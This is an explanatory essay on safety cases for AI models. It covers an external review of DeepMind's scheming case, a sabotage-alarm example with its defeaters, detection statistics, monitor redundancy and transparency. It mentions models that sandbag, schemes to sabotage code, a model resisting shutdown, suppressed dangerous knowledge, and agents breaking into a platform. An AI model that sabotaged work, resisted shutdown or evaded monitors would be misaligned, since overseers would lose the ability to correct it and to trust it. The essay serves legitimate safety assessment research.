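The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro used Assurance 2.0 and spent about four person-months on the work. Bloomfield co-authored their report, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which calls the case unusually explicit by the standards of the field. But the reviewers also found evidence attached directly to claims, undefined terms, and defeaters that Google DeepMind had acknowledged without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

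The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini does not robustly show stealth at the level of the best humans on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. Their grades for situational awareness, the model's grasp of its own circumstances, followed the same pattern.

The tests also gave less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. A developer who ablates the same feature in ten similar model organisms could overcount the evidence in the same way.

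One argument for internal evidence is that test results alone can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that is sandbagging. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had not used interpretability methods to investigate.

Their other objections would apply equally to an ablation experiment. The safety case did not specify whether it covered the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and monitors. It also relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google DeepMind was working to improve, but did not state what would make the case lapse.

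Two reviewers weighed the evidence formally. They found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful. They published no numerical estimates, partly because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Such calculations are better for showing which assumptions matter than for producing a final figure.

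### A fragment of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to use a feature as an alarm for sabotage. The developer might start with this fragment, in which all the details are invented:

- Claim: whenever the model deliberately inserts a security flaw during internal coding work, the feature rises above the alarm threshold.
- Argument: the model needs the feature to sabotage code, so it cannot do so while the feature is inactive.
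- Evidence: the developer trained ten model organisms to insert security flaws. They did so in 600 of 1,000 runs normally, and in 12 of 1,000 runs with the feature ablated.

The 12 runs refute the argument because they show that the organisms can sabotage code without the feature. The claim could still be true if models always use the feature when nobody has ablated it. So the developer checks the 600 ordinary acts of sabotage and finds that the feature rose above the threshold in all of them.

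The developer now has a better argument. The feature accompanied every ordinary act of sabotage, and the ablation suggests that it helps cause sabotage, so the pattern is more likely to continue than if it were a coincidence. The readings from the unaltered organisms are now the main evidence, and the ablation supports them.

An assessor would still raise several defeaters:

| Defeater | Kind | What would answer it |
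|---|---|---|
| The ablation stopped sabotage by making the organisms worse at programming | Undercutting | With the feature ablated, they do equally well on harmless tasks of the same difficulty |
| The developer picked the feature because it worked on these ten organisms | Undercutting | The alarm also works on organisms made after the developer fixed the feature and the threshold |
| A model can sabotage code by a route that leaves the feature inactive | Rebutting | A well-resourced outside team tries to train such a model and fails |
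| The deployed model would acquire the flaw in a different way | Undercutting | The alarm works on organisms made by several training methods, and on flaws that arose by themselves |
| Later training has changed what the feature does | Undercutting | The developer repeats the tests on the released version and after every update |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests answering a rebutting defeater with a claim that denies it. Here, the new claim would be that every route to sabotage activates the feature. The outside team's failure to find a route that leaves it inactive supports this claim only partly, since such a route may exist but be hard to find. The developer would have to list the remaining doubt and weaken the original claim by replacing "whenever" with a stated detection rate.

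The fragment also needs a claim about false alarms, because a feature that is always active would satisfy the original claim but be useless as an alarm.

### Ten detections out of ten

The perfect record on ten organisms puts a limit on the detection rate the developer can claim. Suppose the alarm would miss 26% of models like these. It would then catch all ten with a probability of 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. If the true miss rate were higher than 26%, a perfect record would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 26% the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. It falls slowly as the number of organisms increases:

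| Organisms tested, all detected | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to the ASL-4 interpretability sketch, which imagines success on three organisms. The external reviewers note that developers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the same formula, showing this through testing would take about three billion successes in a row. Engineers in other industries don't rely on testing alone to show such low probabilities, and AI developers can't either.

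The 600 acts of sabotage don't tighten the bound much, because they came from only ten organisms. If an organism uses the same mechanism every time, its later acts add little evidence beyond the first.

The bound applies only if real failures resemble the organisms. Szablewski and colleagues found planted quirks much harder to discover when a model had acquired them during a normal stage of training. If an alarm's performance drops similarly on natural flaws, the true miss rate could be far above 26%, and testing more organisms of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

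### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the developer tests for a hidden dangerous disposition in the model it wants to deploy and finds nothing. How much should this reassure an assessor?

Suppose that 5% of models like this one have such a disposition, and that the test flags 80% of them and 10% of safe models. Out of 10,000 models, 500 would be dangerous and 9,500 safe. The test would pass 100 of the dangerous models and 8,550 of the safe ones, so 100 of the 8,650 models that pass would be dangerous. A clean result would therefore cut the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%.

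But the assessor may doubt that the test works on this model at all, perhaps because the developer validated it only on model organisms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test works as described, and that otherwise it flags 10% of models, whether dangerous or safe. It would pass 100 of the 500 dangerous models if it works and 450 if it doesn't, for an average of 275. The probability that a model is dangerous after a clean result is then 275 / 8,825, or about 3.1%.

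The same numbers give the probability after the test flags the model:

| | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| The test works | 1.2% | 30% |
| There is a 50% chance that it works | 3.1% | 19% |

Doubt about the test weakens a clean result much more than it weakens a flag. Even with the doubt, a flag nearly quadruples the original 5% probability, while a clean result reduces it by less than half. An assessor can therefore take a worrying result seriously while giving little weight to a reassuring one from the same test.

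Making the test more sensitive would help little. Even if the test caught every dangerous model whenever it worked, a clean result would still leave a 2.6% probability that the model is dangerous. Keeping the 80% detection rate but raising the chance that the test works from 50% to 90% would lower that probability to 1.6%. In this example, evidence that the method carries over to the deployed model is more valuable than a better score on the model organisms.

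### Do audits need evidence from inside the model?

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues for using activation patching in audits. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can improve the answers without removing an unsafe reason for giving them. Activation patching tests a specific hypothesis about what is happening inside the model. The test can prove the hypothesis wrong, and other people can repeat it. An auditor could run the same intervention on each new version of a model to see whether a safety-critical circuit still works as before, and an insurer could use the results to estimate risk.

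This argument is strongest for claims about hidden dispositions, because a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them. But needing internal evidence doesn't mean current methods can provide it. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that scale is a problem and that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account of a model's workings doesn't hold up under scrutiny. A false explanation could make an audit worse than having none. Their solution is to design models that are easier to inspect, with separable parts and built-in records of internal activity, but Gao and colleagues' readable models show that this can currently take a lot of compute.

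*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out eight requirements for audits of this kind. Under these requirements, experts in the relevant field, such as medicine or law, define the safety property, and technical auditors locate and validate the circuits involved. The auditors' explanation then has to be translated into the experts' own concepts, with an estimate of how much it covers. If anyone corrects the model, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check for side effects.

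According to the paper, current methods don't meet two of the requirements. They can't locate circuits automatically at scale, and they can't translate what they find into the experts' concepts both faithfully and with measured coverage.

As an example of the translation problem, Barez (2026) notes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that telling a doctor neuron 4567 was active doesn't help them evaluate a diagnosis. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice that the model is wrong, since an explanation that makes people trust a wrong answer has failed.

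The lack of a coverage estimate matters most for the sabotage alarm. An auditor might accept that the feature represents harmful intent and that ablating it stops sabotage in the organisms. But without knowing what share of the model's possible routes to sabotage involve the feature, the auditor can't tell whether the alarm covers nearly all of the risk or a small part of it.

### One safeguard among several

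Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he described interpretability as one useful tool among many. He doesn't expect any area of safety research to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but thinks that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". Developers should combine interpretability with other safeguards so that each can catch some of what the others miss.

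Suppose an internal monitor checks a model's features, a behavioural monitor checks the code the model writes, and each misses 20% of sabotage. If their misses are independent, 4% gets past both (0.2 × 0.2), but if they miss the same cases, 20% does. An imperfect internal monitor can therefore be valuable if it fails on different cases from the behavioural one. A developer who wants credit for using both in a safety case should measure how often they fail together, rather than multiply the two rates.

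Nanda also gave an example of how easy it is to misread an intervention. In an earlier study, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But the edit may only have added a new fact strong enough to override the old one. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer "Rome".

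Nanda thinks that attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge often suppress it rather than remove it, and that someone with full control of the model can undo the suppression fairly easily. A safety case that relies on having removed an ability would need evidence that the ability is gone, because a model that is suppressing it can give the same answers as one that has lost it.

He also recommends trying the simplest method first. When a model resisted being shut down, his team read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When the team told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing its task, the resistance disappeared, and they needed no experiments on the model's internals.

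### Could current evidence support a high-assurance case?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sets a much higher standard for AI systems that outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. A high-assurance safety case for them might have to show that a company's total existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, is below 0.25%. Greenblatt put the chance that companies would manage this at under 20% if such systems arrived within four years.

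Greenblatt's reasoning about scheming uses the same kind of calculation as the clean-result example. If the model's design, experiments on model organisms and behavioural tests all looked favourable, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to around 3%. Lowering it further to 0.25% would take additional evidence that favours safety by about 13 to 1.

A clean result from the test in the example favours safety by only 4.5 to 1, because safe models pass 90% of the time and dangerous ones 20% of the time. If the assessor gives the test only a 50% chance of working on this model, the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1. Under the example's assumptions, the ratio can't reach 13 to 1 unless the assessor is at least 92% sure that the test works on this model, however sensitive the test is. Greenblatt expects such confidence to be hard to get for methods that use a model's internals,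 because researchers struggle to build test cases that resemble real scheming.

Estimates also depend heavily on the assessor's starting probability. An assessor who starts at 20% instead of 5% ends up at about 5% after a clean result from a test that works, and at 13% if there is only an even chance that the test works. Two careful people can therefore accept the same experiment and disagree about whether to deploy the model.

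Greenblatt's conclusion concerns very capable systems and a very strict standard. A developer of a weaker model can often rely on the model's limitations or on monitoring, so it needs to rely less on internal evidence. He also thinks analysing risk is useful even when a developer can't make a safety case, particularly if the results could help people choose better safeguards or provide clear evidence of danger. He is less enthusiastic about tests whose bad results wouldn't change anyone's actions. An assessor could ask a developer to state, before running an ablation, which result would delay deployment.

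Bowman explains that Anthropic called its pilot document a "risk report" because in other industries "safety case" often implies rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics, which AI safety lacks. He was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions that would emerge later, but did not think Anthropic could rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes a model act out of character.

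Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence rather than on writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. On this view, an ablation result can be useful before the safety argument is complete. If it shows that a monitor misses some kinds of sabotage, the developer can fix the monitor or restrict how people use the model.

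### Who should be able to check the evidence?

Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that much of the current discussion about verifying companies' claims is premature, because the claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should first help produce more evidence, and publish as much of it as possible so that readers can form their own views.

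Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Independent scientists, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Openness is especially useful for ablation and steering, because readers need all the results to see whether a conclusion depends on the experimenter's choices. But publishing everything could weaken a safeguard. A detailed description of a monitored feature might help someone train a model to avoid activating it, or end up in the training data of later models. Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't always possible. METR published its methods for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but not its prompts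 or code.

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend that developers disclose the existence of any evidence that must stay confidential, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access to it. Review is strongest when outsiders run tests themselves. They could test the sabotage alarm by training their own model organisms, without telling the developer which ones have a flaw, and seeing which ones the alarm catches.
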